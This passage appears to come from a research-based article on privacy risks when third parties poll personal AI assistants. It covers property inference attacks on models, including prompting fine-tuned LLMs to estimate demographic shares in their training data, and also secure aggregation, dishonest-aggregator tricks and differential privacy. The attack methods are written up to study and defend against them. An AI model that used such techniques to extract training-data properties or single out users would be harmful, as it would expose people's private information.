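n = α(1 − α) / ω

Here α is the true share and ω is the attack's average squared error. If the true share is 50% and the attack's estimate is typically off by five percentage points, ω is 0.0025 and n is 100, meaning the attacker has learned as much as it would from 100 accurate answers.

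In their experiments, Suri and Evans gave the attacker the target's weights and hundreds of comparison models for each candidate share.

| What the target model predicts | Share the attacker estimates | Typical error, in points | Worth in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census data | Women | 23 | 9 |
| Income, from census data | White people | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, from celebrity photos | Women | 17 | 11 |
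| Sex, from celebrity photos | Young people | 22 | 5 |
| Age group, from hand X-rays | Female patients | 3 | 269 |

The last column is an average over different true shares. Most of these attacks revealed little, and the estimated share of white people was hardly better than always guessing 50%. Attacks on the X-ray model and on a model trained on a citation network revealed far more than most.

Attacks improve, so low leakage in one study doesn't show that a model is safe. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) built an attack that needs only the target model's answers. On a newer census dataset, it correctly distinguished training sets with 20% women from those with 50% in 89.8% of cases, compared with 53.4% for the better of two earlier attacks with the same access. The new attack usually worked with only five comparison models per population. It was less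 accurate but still worked when the target returned labels without probabilities.

By the researchers' measure, 89.8% accuracy is equivalent to seeing about two records, but for this kind of two-way choice their formula gives only a minimum. A standard binomial calculation suggests that someone questioning people at random would need about 15 answers to match that accuracy. A third party could get far more answers than that by asking assistants directly, so reading a model is mainly useful to someone who can't ask. It also requires data that resemble the target's training data, which Suri and colleagues call a strong assumption.

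Of the defenses tested, rebalancing the training data worked best. For example, a trainer whose dataset is 70% female could drop women's records until the sexes are equal in number. This reduced the attack's average accuracy to about 60% or less on three datasets, where guessing would score 50%. But the trainer has to know in advance which share to hide, and on the X-ray data, rebalancing raised the model's precision for some groups and lowered it for others, by up to 20%.

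### Estimating what a language model was trained on

Language models are easier to attack in one respect, because they can write new text that resembles their training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then gave each model openings such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 texts per opening, had GPT-4o label each patient's sex, and counted the labels.

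Some of the models had learned to continue the whole conversation, including the patient's part. With Llama 3 trained this way, the count missed the true share by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average, which is roughly as accurate as a random survey of more than a thousand patients.

Other models were trained only to produce the doctor's replies, so they were less likely to absorb what patients said about themselves. With Llama 3 trained this way, the same method missed by 6 to 24 percentage points. Huang and colleagues did better overall with a second attack, which compares how often the target and the attacker's own models use revealing words such as "female". It missed by 7 to 11 points, but the attacker needs similar data and must know how the owner trained the target. Asking the model directly for the percentage gave errors of up to 20 points.

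The researchers also estimated how common certain diagnoses were in 50,000 conversations. When Llama 3 was trained on whole conversations, the estimate for mental disorders (5.1% of the data) was off by 0.6 percentage points. The estimate for childbirth (10.6%) was off by 4.6 points, nearly half the true figure. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models reluctant to write about pregnancy and abortion.

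A company that fine-tuned one shared assistant on many users' chats could expose its users as a group in the same way. But when an adapter is trained on one person's history, the "population" is that person's messages, and the share that mention an illness is a personal fact.

### Using alignment training to hide a share

In June 2026, the same team proposed a defense that changes what the finished model writes without changing the training data (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*). The model's owner picks a target, such as 50% of texts being about women. If the model's share is below that, further training favors texts about women until the share approaches the target.

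The team used two alignment methods, which developers normally use to make models helpful and safe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write a batch of texts and rewards those that move the share toward the target. The table gives results for models trained on whole medical conversations, and a larger error means better protection.

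| Defense | Error when counting texts, in points | Error of word-frequency attack, in points | Answer quality (F1 score, maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Rebalanced data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Always guessing 50% would miss by 13 points. Both alignment methods therefore made the counting attack useless without harming the model's answers, but the word-frequency attack still did better than guessing. Rebalancing stopped both attacks here, but it requires the original data and a new round of training. On a second dataset, of medical calculations, it also reduced the model's accuracy from 37.4% to 34.9%.

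The protection was weaker against openings not used in the alignment training. Estimates from counting were then off by 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defense. A badly chosen target can also make an estimate more accurate. When the team set the target for two diagnoses at 5%, estimates of digestive disorders became less accurate, as intended. But the true share of mental disorders was 5.1%, so DPO reduced the error there from 2.9 points to 0.6. An outsider could not tell that this estimate had become more reliable.

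Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could use the defense to hide things the public ought to know, such as a demographic bias in the training data. A more basic limit is that the defense can't protect anyone from the owner, who can measure a share before hiding it from outsiders. It therefore offers no protection from a third party that trained the model itself or asked the assistants directly.

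### Harm without an identified victim

In November 2017, the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' combined running and cycling routes, with no names attached. Two months later, observers noticed that the map revealed military bases in countries such as Afghanistan and Syria, where few local people used the app. The map put soldiers who had never installed Strava at risk along with those who had, because an attacker could use it to locate a base without identifying any individual user.

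Floridi, in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, compares an ordinary person to a tank that is targeted because it belongs to a column. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, ask whether a group can have privacy beyond the sum of its members' privacy. They argue that an analyst creates a group by choosing a property. The employer in the town, for example, created the group "workers who would accept a pay cut" by asking about it. The members of such a group don't know one another, or even that the group exists, so they can hardly object to what someone does with it. Taylor and colleagues think the group's privacy can still be infringed.

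The case against the employer is that each worker who gets a lower offer loses money, including those who never owned an assistant. This doesn't depend on the workers holding a right as a group, and it is hard to see how strangers picked out by a question could hold one.

In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Mühlhoff uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from a statistic about many people to a bet on one of them. For example, an insurer takes this step when it charges Alice more because she smokes and smokers get cancer more often, and the bet can harm her whether or not it turns out to be right.

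If the employer learned that renters accept pay cuts more readily than homeowners and then offered a particular renter less, it would be using a group statistic to guess about an individual. Cutting everyone's pay by the same amount would use the statistic without guessing about any individual, and group privacy would describe that problem better.

Mühlhoff also thinks individual consent can't solve the problem, because people who share their data help others make predictions about those who don't. European data protection law doesn't solve it either, since it covers personal data but not anonymized data or, in Mühlhoff's view, models trained on anonymized data. Mühlhoff lists federated learning and differential privacy as protections against re-identifying people in a dataset, but considers prediction a separate threat and calls for limits on the predictive power companies can build up.

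Many privacy specialists define privacy more narrowly. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 panelists agreed that meaningful attribute disclosure applies only to people in the dataset, and that objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework. This is partly a dispute about the word "privacy", and the town's workers would earn less under either definition.

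### Comparison with polls and censuses

Polls and censuses produce the same kind of figures, and most people consider them useful. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) quotes a US Census Bureau example. In Montana, 89.4% of respondents to the 2010 census reported being white and no other race, so anyone can guess with high confidence how a Montanan named Bob answered. The Bureau deliberately permits such guesses because they rest on a statistic about the group, not on Bob's own response. A defender of the employer could argue that polling assistants is acceptable for the same reason.

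People who answer a poll have agreed to do so, whereas assistants can be questioned in secret. Secret questioning wrongs the assistants' owners, but consent from everyone who answered would not protect the rest of the population. We also don't always insist on consent, since US law requires people to answer the census. Refusal matters more because it can make the results less accurate. If members of a religious minority distrust a pollster, many will hang up, and a government will get a poor estimate of how many would join a protest. Assistants that answer automatically would take this protection away from the whole group.

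A census office also publishes its questions in advance, so journalists, courts and legislators can object. Covert probing avoids that scrutiny. But publicity helps only if it comes before people answer. Strava put the soldiers at risk by making its map public.

Equal access to the result can make a negotiation fairer. If the workers' union also knows that only 30% would accept a pay cut, it can bargain harder. But the religious minority gains little from learning how many of its members would protest when the government has the same number and controls the police. Companies and campaigns often commission private polls, and few people object, so secrecy alone can't make a survey wrong.

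The better argument against covert probing is that people have no chance to refuse it and it costs little. A pollster pays for every interview and can ask only so many questions before people lose patience. A third party with access to assistants could ask far more questions, and about much smaller groups. A national poll of 1,000 people would probably include none of a town's 40 nurses, but a survey of assistants could cover just those nurses, or just the five who work on one ward.

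In a small group, an average can reveal individual answers. If all five nurses in a group would accept a pay cut, the figure of 100% reveals every nurse's answer. If each has an independent 80% chance of accepting, this will happen about a third of the time. An average can also reveal a lot about individuals in a large group when its members are alike. In Montana, for example, guessing that someone is white would be right about nine times out of ten.

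Statistical agencies often withhold figures for very small groups. A similar rule for assistants would help the five nurses, but the employer could still learn what share of the whole town would accept a pay cut.

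## Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows an aggregator only the sum of many devices' inputs. That would be enough for the employer, who wanted only a percentage. The employer could learn that 30% of the town's workers would accept a pay cut, but not which ones.

Google's engineers developed the best-known version of secure aggregation for federated learning. When a phone trains a keyboard model on its user's typing, the change it uploads can reveal words the user typed. The server needs only the sum of the changes from many phones, which may show that somebody typed a word but not who. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) showed how a server can compute this sum without seeing the separate uploads.

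### Masks that cancel in the sum

Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its input and the other subtracts it. When the server adds up everything it receives, the masks cancel and only the sum of the inputs remains.

Suppose the assistants of Ana, Ben and Carla answer a question with 1 for yes or 0 for no. To keep the numbers small, they count around a dial from 0 to 9, so 12 becomes 2 and −1 becomes 9. Ana and Ben's devices share the mask 7, Ana and Carla's share 4, and Ben and Carla's share 8. In each pair, the device whose owner's name comes first in the alphabet adds the mask.

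| Device | Answer | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | 1 + 7 + 4 = 12 | 2 |
| Ben's | 0 | 0 − 7 + 8 = 1 | 1 |
| Carla's | 1 | 1 − 4 − 8 = −11 | 9 |
| Sum | 2 | | 12, or 2 on the dial |

The server receives 2, 1 and 9, from which it can calculate that two people's assistants answered yes. It can't identify which two, because any other pair of yes answers would have produced the same three numbers under different, equally likely masks.

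For any number of devices in a fixed order, device u sends

yᵤ = xᵤ + Σ sᵤᵥ − Σ sᵥᵤ (mod R)

Here xᵤ is device u's input and R is the number of positions on the dial, which must be larger than the highest possible total. The first sum covers the masks that u shares with devices later in the order, and the second covers those it shares with earlier devices.

When the input is a model update with a million numbers, each mask must also contain a million numbers. To avoid sending the masks, each pair of devices uses public keys to agree on a short secret, which both devices expand into the same million random-looking numbers.

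### When a device drops out

This basic scheme fails if a phone goes offline before sending its number. Without Carla's 9, for example, the server gets 2 + 1 = 3, although only Ana's assistant said yes. The sum still contains the 4 and the 8 that Carla's number would have cancelled. If the server could recover those two masks, it could subtract them and get 3 − 12 = −9, which is the correct count of 1 on the dial.

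Each device therefore splits the key that generates its masks into shares and gives one to every other device in advance. A set number of shares, the threshold, can rebuild the key, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. With a threshold of two, for example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share could be a point on that line. Two points determine the line, but a line through only one of them could cross the axis anywhere.

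Secret sharing can expose Carla's answer if her phone was only slow. Its 9 might arrive after the server has recovered the masks, and the server could then calculate 9 + 4 + 8 = 21, or 1 on the dial, which is her answer. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely claiming that Carla's phone had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by having each device add a second mask, which it also splits into shares. If Carla's second mask is 5, Carla's phone sends 4 instead of 9. If the phone drops out, the server can request the shares that remove Carla's paired masks from the other devices. Otherwise, it can request the shares that remove the second mask. Honest devices never give out both kinds of share for the same person, so the second mask still hides a message that arrives late.

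A dishonest server might tell some devices that Carla's phone had dropped out and others that it hadn't. If the threshold is above half the group, the server can't collect enough shares of both kinds from separate sets of devices. In the version designed for dishonest servers, devices also sign the list of survivors and stop if too few have signed the same list. The threshold must be higher if some devices may be secretly working with the server. With a threshold of 667 in a group of 1,000, up to 333 devices could collude with the server, and any total it learned would still include data from at least 334 honest devices.

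In the researchers' test with 1,000 devices and inputs of 100,000 numbers, each device needed less than two seconds of computing. The server needed about five seconds when every device stayed online and almost seven minutes when 30% dropped out, because it had to reconstruct and remove their masks.

### Counting with two servers

Masking suits long inputs such as model updates but is inefficient for single answers. By the researchers' formula for data traffic, a device in a group of 1,000 would exchange about 220 kilobytes of keys and shares to report one yes or no. It would also have to stay online for several rounds of messages.

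A design called Prio needs only one upload per answer, because it uses two servers. The device splits its answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and encrypts one for each server. On a dial from 0 to 9, for example, a yes, counted as 1, might become 7 and 4, because their sum wraps around to 1. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the devices, and combining the two sums gives the number of yeses.

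The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is preparing one for running such counts. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes how devices upload their reports, how the two servers process them, and how a "collector" obtains the total. In the persuasion scenario, the third party would be the collector. Individual answers stay hidden as long as at least one server follows the protocol, but a third party that controlled both servers could read every answer.

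The servers can also detect invalid inputs without learning the valid ones. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the current form of Prio, which does this. In a survey of people's heights, for example, the servers could reject a claim of 400 cm but couldn't tell whether someone who reported 180 cm was telling the truth.

Neither document is a finished standard. The protocol reached its twentieth draft on October 21, 2026, and its working group has recorded consensus on it, but its completion still depends on another document it refers to. The Prio specification was also still a draft in August. However, *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) describes a working service, Divvi Up, that already collects usage statistics by splitting data between two servers. Divvi Up's engineers have helped write the protocol since 2021.

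### What the third party still learns

In the running example, the third party asks 39,000 assistants about wording A and another 39,000 about wording B. With secure aggregation, it might learn that A received 19,500 yeses and B received 19,890. It couldn't find out how any one assistant answered, but the two totals are enough to show that B is the better choice.

Secure aggregation therefore protects the privacy of people whose assistants answer, but it does not make persuasion tuning harder. It could even make tuning easier if hiding individual answers leads users or providers to let assistants answer more questions.

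The same is true of learning about a population. The employer would still get its 30% figure, and masking would not make it less accurate. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found something similar in tests of model training, where a malicious server that received only summed updates from a group of clients could still extract information about the distribution of their data.

The third party can also get more than one number from each round, because an input can be a list. An assistant could send a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for "wording B, aged 30 to 39, yes". Adding up these lists would show how well each wording works in each age group, which would help the third party decide whom to send each wording to.

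### Minimum group sizes

A total reveals little about each person only if enough people contribute to it. In the earlier example, the total for five nurses would reveal every answer about a third of the time. With 20 such nurses, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

The IETF draft requires the two servers to withhold a total until it covers an agreed minimum number of reports. It also advises devices not to take part if that minimum is too low. But it doesn't recommend a figure, because the right one depends on the question and on the other protections in use.

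The minimum applies to the whole batch, so it does not protect small categories when the inputs are lists. If a batch of 10,000 reports included only one person over 90, the breakdown by age would show that person's answer. To prevent this, the servers would also need a minimum for each category.

Minimum group sizes would hardly affect a persuader. A rule that every total must cover at least 1,000 people would stop the employer from surveying a single hospital ward, but a persuader already needs 39,000 answers for each wording to compare A and B reliably.

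### How a dishonest aggregator can single someone out

Some third parties may want individual answers as well as the total. An aggregator that violates the protocol can sometimes recover individual answers, even from large groups.

One way to learn a person's answer is to subtract two totals. If 1,000 assistants give 412 yeses and the same group without Ana's gives 411, Ana's assistant said yes. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large. The IETF draft prevents such comparisons by letting the servers count each report only once and release each batch only once. But an assistant that answers the same question again produces a new report, which the servers can count in another batch. Protecting against this would also require limiting repeated questions or adding noise to the totals, as differential privacy does.

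Repeated questions may be a bigger problem with local assistants than in federated learning. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese discuss an earlier attack that separates individual contributions by comparing many rounds in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021). The attack works only if the model and each user's data stay the same and the server knows who took part in each round. They consider it impractical in large deployments, where a device will probably take part only once. But a third party could easily ask overlapping groups the same question several times, and the assistants of people with stable opinions would probably give the same answer each time.

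Alternatively, the aggregator can fill a group with fake devices. If 999 of 1,000 devices are fake, the aggregator knows their answers and can subtract them from the total to get the one real answer. A minimum group size doesn't help, because the servers count the fakes too. The remedy is to make devices prove they are genuine, for instance through a user's login or an identity built into the hardware. Geoghegan and colleagues leave this optional because some apps have no practical way to do it. They also suggest sending reports through a proxy that removes identifying details, so that an aggregator that isolates one answer may not know whose it is.

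Bonawitz and colleagues' masking protocol has the same weakness. A server that could pose as all the other devices in Carla's group would receive every share of her secrets. The protocol therefore requires either a trusted registry of the devices' keys or a server that behaves honestly when the devices first exchange keys. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), which describes an earlier version of the protocol, suggests having outsiders audit the small program that handles this first step, or running it on hardware that can prove which program it is running. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds further checks on the server but also assumes an honest setup.

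The aggregator can also send different models to different users. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can give one user the real model and everyone else an altered model that always returns an update of zero. The sum then equals the one real update, however many users take part. This works even if the secure aggregation protocol is perfect, because the server has tampered with the updates before the devices mask them.

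A subtler version of the attack watches only two of the model's parameters. The server prepares the target's copy so that training changes these two only if the target's data contain a particular image. Training never changes them in anyone else's copy, so any change to them in the sum comes from the target. In tests, the attack was right about 99% of the time when the target trained on up to 128 images at once.

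A third party could do something similar with questions, by asking Ana's assistant whether Ana would join a protest and asking 999 others whether two plus two is five. If the other 999 all answered no, the total would reveal what Ana's assistant answered. Ana's assistant would receive nothing strange, and the others would receive only an odd question.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that devices exchange signed copies or fingerprints of the model they received and stop if these differ. Another option is to derive the masks partly from the model, so that they cancel only if every device received the same one. The second option adds no extra round of messages, but both depend on a trusted registry of keys.

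These checks would need adjusting for a comparison of wordings, because assistants receive different wordings on purpose. One solution would be to send every device the same package containing both wordings and let each device randomly choose one to answer. The devices could then confirm that they all received the same package.

### Whether devices can detect an attack

Researchers have also looked for ways a device could detect an attack by itself. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies an attack in which the orchestrator, the server that runs federated training, singles out one client. The orchestrator repeatedly sends that client a model built only from the client's own updates, instead of the average of everyone's models. The model then memorizes the client's data, which makes it easier to attack. On images of handwritten digits, the AUC of an attack that guessed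 whether an image was in the client's data rose from 51%, close to chance, to 70%.

A client can check whether the server is averaging its update with other people's by adding a small secret pattern to the update. Averaging should almost erase the pattern, so if it comes back at nearly full strength, the server has probably left the other updates out. The client can also mislabel a few of its training examples and check whether the returned model has kept the mistakes.

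With one target, both methods detected the attack in the first round on all five datasets, though mislabeling also raised many false alarms on some. With several targets, the secret pattern worked on only one dataset. Mislabeling still worked on all five, but took ten rounds on one of them. A client with very unusual data might also wrongly flag an honest server, since no other client's updates would counteract its own.

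El Mestari and colleagues note that masking already blocks this attack, because a server that adds up only some of the masked updates gets a meaningless result. Their tests are therefore most useful in systems without masking.

A server can try to extract users' data by altering the model. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) found that clients could detect four recent attacks of this kind by looking for unlikely patterns in the weights or unusual behavior during training. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that such attacks are limited in practice and that basic monitoring often reveals them.

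None of these tests would catch a persuader that follows the protocol. They detect signs that a server has singled someone out or tampered with a model, and a third party that wants only the total has no reason to do either.

### Uses and side effects

Secure aggregation is most useful when the aggregator has a good reason to want a statistic but nobody should see the individual answers. For example, an assistant's provider might want to know how often the assistant fails to book an appointment. With secure aggregation, a curious employee, a hacker or a court could not obtain one user's record from the provider's server, because the server never had it. In Bonawitz and colleagues' 2016 design, someone who broke into the server after the key exchange could not unmask the messages, even with a full log of them.

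Users would still have to judge whether the statistic itself was acceptable. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that an app could show people a count's settings and ask for consent before sending a report. In their example, people decide whether they trust the two servers. Someone whose assistant was helping tune a slogan would also need to know who wanted the total and why.

*CQSA* (2026) notes that hiding individual updates from the server also makes misbehaving clients harder to spot. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol doesn't check inputs, so a dishonest device could double its values undetected. Prio's checks would catch a vote of 2 in a yes-or-no survey but not a false yes, which complicates the filtering that robust aggregation relies on.

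People who investigate third parties would have the same difficulty. The text searches that exposed trackers on chatbot sites would find nothing in masked answers, which look like random numbers. Investigators would learn more from the questions, which have to reach each assistant in readable form.

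## Differential privacy

Secure aggregation gives the aggregator exact totals, so subtracting one from another can reveal Ana's answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. If either total could be off by a few, a difference of one reveals very little about Ana.

### The formal guarantee

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. A randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

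Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose D includes Ana's answer and D′ doesn't. Her answer can then make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The condition also applies with the two datasets swapped, so her answer can't make any result less likely by more than the same factor. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

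The guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, so it protects Ana even in a group filled with fake devices, as long as an honest party adds the noise.

Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) interprets δ as the probability that the entire dataset leaks. Designers therefore usually keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

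### Who adds the noise

In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the true answers and adds noise to the total. One person can change a count by at most one, so a little noise is enough. With the usual method, the noise is typically about 1.4/ε. At ε = 1, a count of 19,890 yeses for wording B would be off by one or two, whereas random variation in who answers shifts such a count by about 99. Even at ε = 0.1, the third party would need only about 2% more answers to make up for the noise.

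The central form therefore protects each person while barely hindering a persuader. It also requires someone trustworthy to hold the true answers, and here the party that collects them is the threat. Sanjaya and colleagues consider the same problem in model training, where a third party combines updates from devices it doesn't own. They rule out the central form because the data would have to leave the device before anyone added noise. They use the local form, in which each device adds noise to its own data before sending it.

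As a compromise, each server in the two-server design described earlier could add noise to its share of the total, so users would have to trust only one of the two. But the noise would still be small, so the persuader would get an accurate total.

Even the local form protects users only if the software that adds the noise is trustworthy. In federated training, the aggregator usually supplies the program that runs on each device, and that program sees the raw data. A malicious or faulty program could add too little noise, or none. With DataGuard, the device's chip adds the noise and tags the result as safe, and trusted system software lets only tagged data leave the device. In simulations of four chip designs, this slowed training by less than 0.3%.

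DataGuard covers training updates, not an assistant's answers. But an assistant could divide the work the same way, with the third party supplying the question and the user's device adding noise to the reply. A website's script or a tool maker's add-on should never be what adds the noise.

### Noise on a single yes or no

Randomized response is the simplest local method for yes-or-no questions, and researchers first devised it for surveys. The device sends its true answer with probability

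e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. University of Washington's *Lecture 26* gives it as an example of an ε-differentially private method. At ε = 1, the device sends the true answer 73% of the time. If it reports that Ana would join a protest, Ana can plausibly reply that the report was noise.

The totals remain informative. In the running example, noise at ε = 1 would change the shares of yeses for A and B from 50% and 51% to 50% and about 50.46%, so the third party has to detect a gap of 0.46 points instead of one point. When the shares are near 50%, this multiplies the number of answers it needs by

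1 / tanh²(ε/2)

Here tanh(ε/2), which equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), is the fraction of the gap that survives the noise.

| ε per answer | Chance that the device sends its true answer | Gap left between A and B, in points | Answers needed per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1 | 39,000 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 39,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 42,000 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.50 | 157,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 184,000 |
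| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 15.7 million |

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers generally advise against exceeding the value of 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

With this kind of noise, a comparison needs more answers but is still possible, because random errors cancel out as answers accumulate. A campaign that accepts an 84% chance of choosing B would need about 23,000 answers per wording at ε = 1, compared with 5,000 without noise.

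The noise limits small operators most. With 100,000 assistants answering once each, a third party could reliably detect a gap of about 0.9 points without noise, 1.9 points at ε = 1 and 18 points at ε = 0.1. A company with far more users could detect small gaps despite the noise. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the company's local system already covers hundreds of millions of people. With one answer from each of 300 million assistants, an operator could run more than 800 comparisons that each detect a one-point gap at ε = 1, or nine at ε = 0.1.

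### Privacy budgets and repeated questions

Every further answer from the same person reveals a little more. By a rule called composition, the total loss is at most the sum of the separate losses:

ε_total ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

A privacy budget limits the total privacy loss. In the training systems that Sanjaya and colleagues describe, each round uses part of the budget, and training stops when it runs out.

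Suppose a persuader wants to run ten comparisons, each reliable enough to detect a one-point gap, and every user has a total privacy budget of ε = 1. If the persuader asks different users' assistants each time, each assistant can use the whole budget on one answer, and the ten comparisons take about 3.7 million assistants in total. If it asks the same assistants all ten questions, each answer gets only ε = 0.1, and it needs 31 million assistants, more than eight times as many.

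The budget thus nearly stops reuse, but a persuader with enough users can still ask each of them once.

The budget matters much more for Ana herself. If a third party asked her assistant the same question nine times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, most of the replies would match the true answer 93% of the time. If the nine replies shared a total budget of ε = 1, the majority would be right only 57% of the time.

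This protection depends on counting every question about Ana against one budget. If ten companies each had a separate budget of 1 and pooled their results, her total privacy loss could reach 10. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because losses accumulate over a lifetime and across many databases.

### Apple's daily reports

Apple's early system renewed its privacy budget every day. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that each item a Mac sent had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 per day. After 30 days, the bound would be 480, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, though, so it doesn't prove that anyone could learn much in practice.

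Gadotti and colleagues tested what someone could learn from Count Mean Sketch, the method Apple devices used to report emojis and visited websites. Apple set ε at 4 for emojis and 8 for websites, and collected one report of each kind per day. To report an emoji, the device turns it into a list of 1,024 bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with a probability of about 12% (about 2% for websites). Many emojis share the same position in the list, which further hides the user's choice.

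In a pool inference attack, the attacker sorts items into groups, such as emojis of the same skin tone, and tries to infer which group the user chooses most. For each group, the attacker calculates how likely the user's entire series of noisy reports would be if that group were the favorite. One report reveals little, but 90 reports from someone with a strong preference tend to favor the same group. The attack works better if the attacker knows how popular each emoji is overall, which the aggregator does because the system is designed to measure popularity.

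Random guessing among six skin tones would be right 17% of the time. Against simulated users, the better-informed attack was right 29% of the time after seven reports and 64% after 180. It also accurately estimated how likely each guess was to be correct, so an attacker could concentrate on the easiest targets. After 90 reports, the 5% of guesses rated most likely to be correct were all correct. On real emoji use from Twitter, the attack guessed correctly for 82.5% of the most predictable fifth of users after 180 reports.

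The researchers also tried to infer which of five political groups of news sites a simulated user preferred. When news sites made up a fifth of a user's visits and most of those visits were to one group, the attack was right 91% of the time after 90 reports.

Apple says it discards user identifiers when reports arrive, which would prevent anyone from linking reports from the same person. Gadotti and colleagues reply that this safeguard relies on trusting Apple, whereas local differential privacy is supposed to work without trust in the collector.

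A third party could do the same to someone's assistant without repeating a question. It might test ten slogans about taxes and ten about immigration, with fresh noise added to each reply. No single reply would expose the user, but together the replies could reveal the user's politics. A shop or website where people log in could easily link one user's replies.

Gadotti and colleagues discuss several defenses. A smaller ε and a limit on the number of reports both weaken the attack, but make the statistics less accurate. Some systems, such as Google's RAPPOR, have the device store a noisy answer and reuse it. This would help against repeated questions, but less against new ones on the same subject. Reports can also go through an intermediary, called a shuffler, that mixes them so the collector can't tell which came from the same device. Apple and Google used this approach for COVID-19 exposure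 notifications. It fails if the shuffler and the collector work together. It would also leave a persuader's totals intact, since shuffling answers doesn't change their sum.

### Polling devices with synthetic messages

Apple's newer system, which compares artificial emails with real ones on people's devices, also relies on noisy replies. Apple described it in 2025 together with a similar system for Genmoji, a feature that creates an emoji from a written prompt. For Genmoji, Apple queries randomly chosen devices about whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them. A device may return the true answer, a different fragment chosen at random, or a report of no match.

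Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. It receives the replies without an IP address or an ID it could link to an account. It uses the same noise system for the artificial emails. The announcement doesn't give a value for ε, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the guarantee is or how quickly repeated polling weakens it.

A threshold of hundreds protects unusual prompts, which are the most likely to identify someone. It would hardly affect a persuader, and neither would a minimum group size.

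### Why conclusions about everyone stay exposed

Differential privacy permits some harms by design, even with perfect noise and a strict budget. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help her if it leads her to quit.

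Dwork notes that in data analysis, the analyst and the adversary are the same party. Encryption can hide a message from everyone except its recipient, but any statistic that informs the analyst also informs the adversary. Differential privacy therefore limits the harm that comes from taking part in the analysis, but not the harm that comes from its conclusions.

Persuasion tuning and the employer's survey cause the second kind of harm, which reaches people whether or not their own assistants answered.

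Many specialists think that a definition of privacy should allow such conclusions. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that if we judge privacy by comparing what an observer knows before and after a data release, even "smoking causes cancer" counts as a privacy violation. In 2021, experts on differential privacy and cryptography titled their response to a paper about the US census *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

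Differential privacy allows inferences about people from population-wide patterns. There is a good reason for this, since a rule against all such inferences would also forbid medical research. But a survey used for covert persuasion can satisfy the same guarantee as one used for medical research, so meeting the guarantee doesn't show that a survey is harmless.

The differential privacy guarantee could even make people more willing to take part in a harmful crowdsourcing effort. Ana's assistant could truthfully tell her that her answer will barely affect which slogan the campaign chooses, and the other 77,999 assistants could truthfully tell their users the same. Yet the campaign needs their combined answers to choose reliably. The guarantee therefore gives no one a reason to refuse, even when everyone would be better off if they all refused.

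### Models trained with differential privacy

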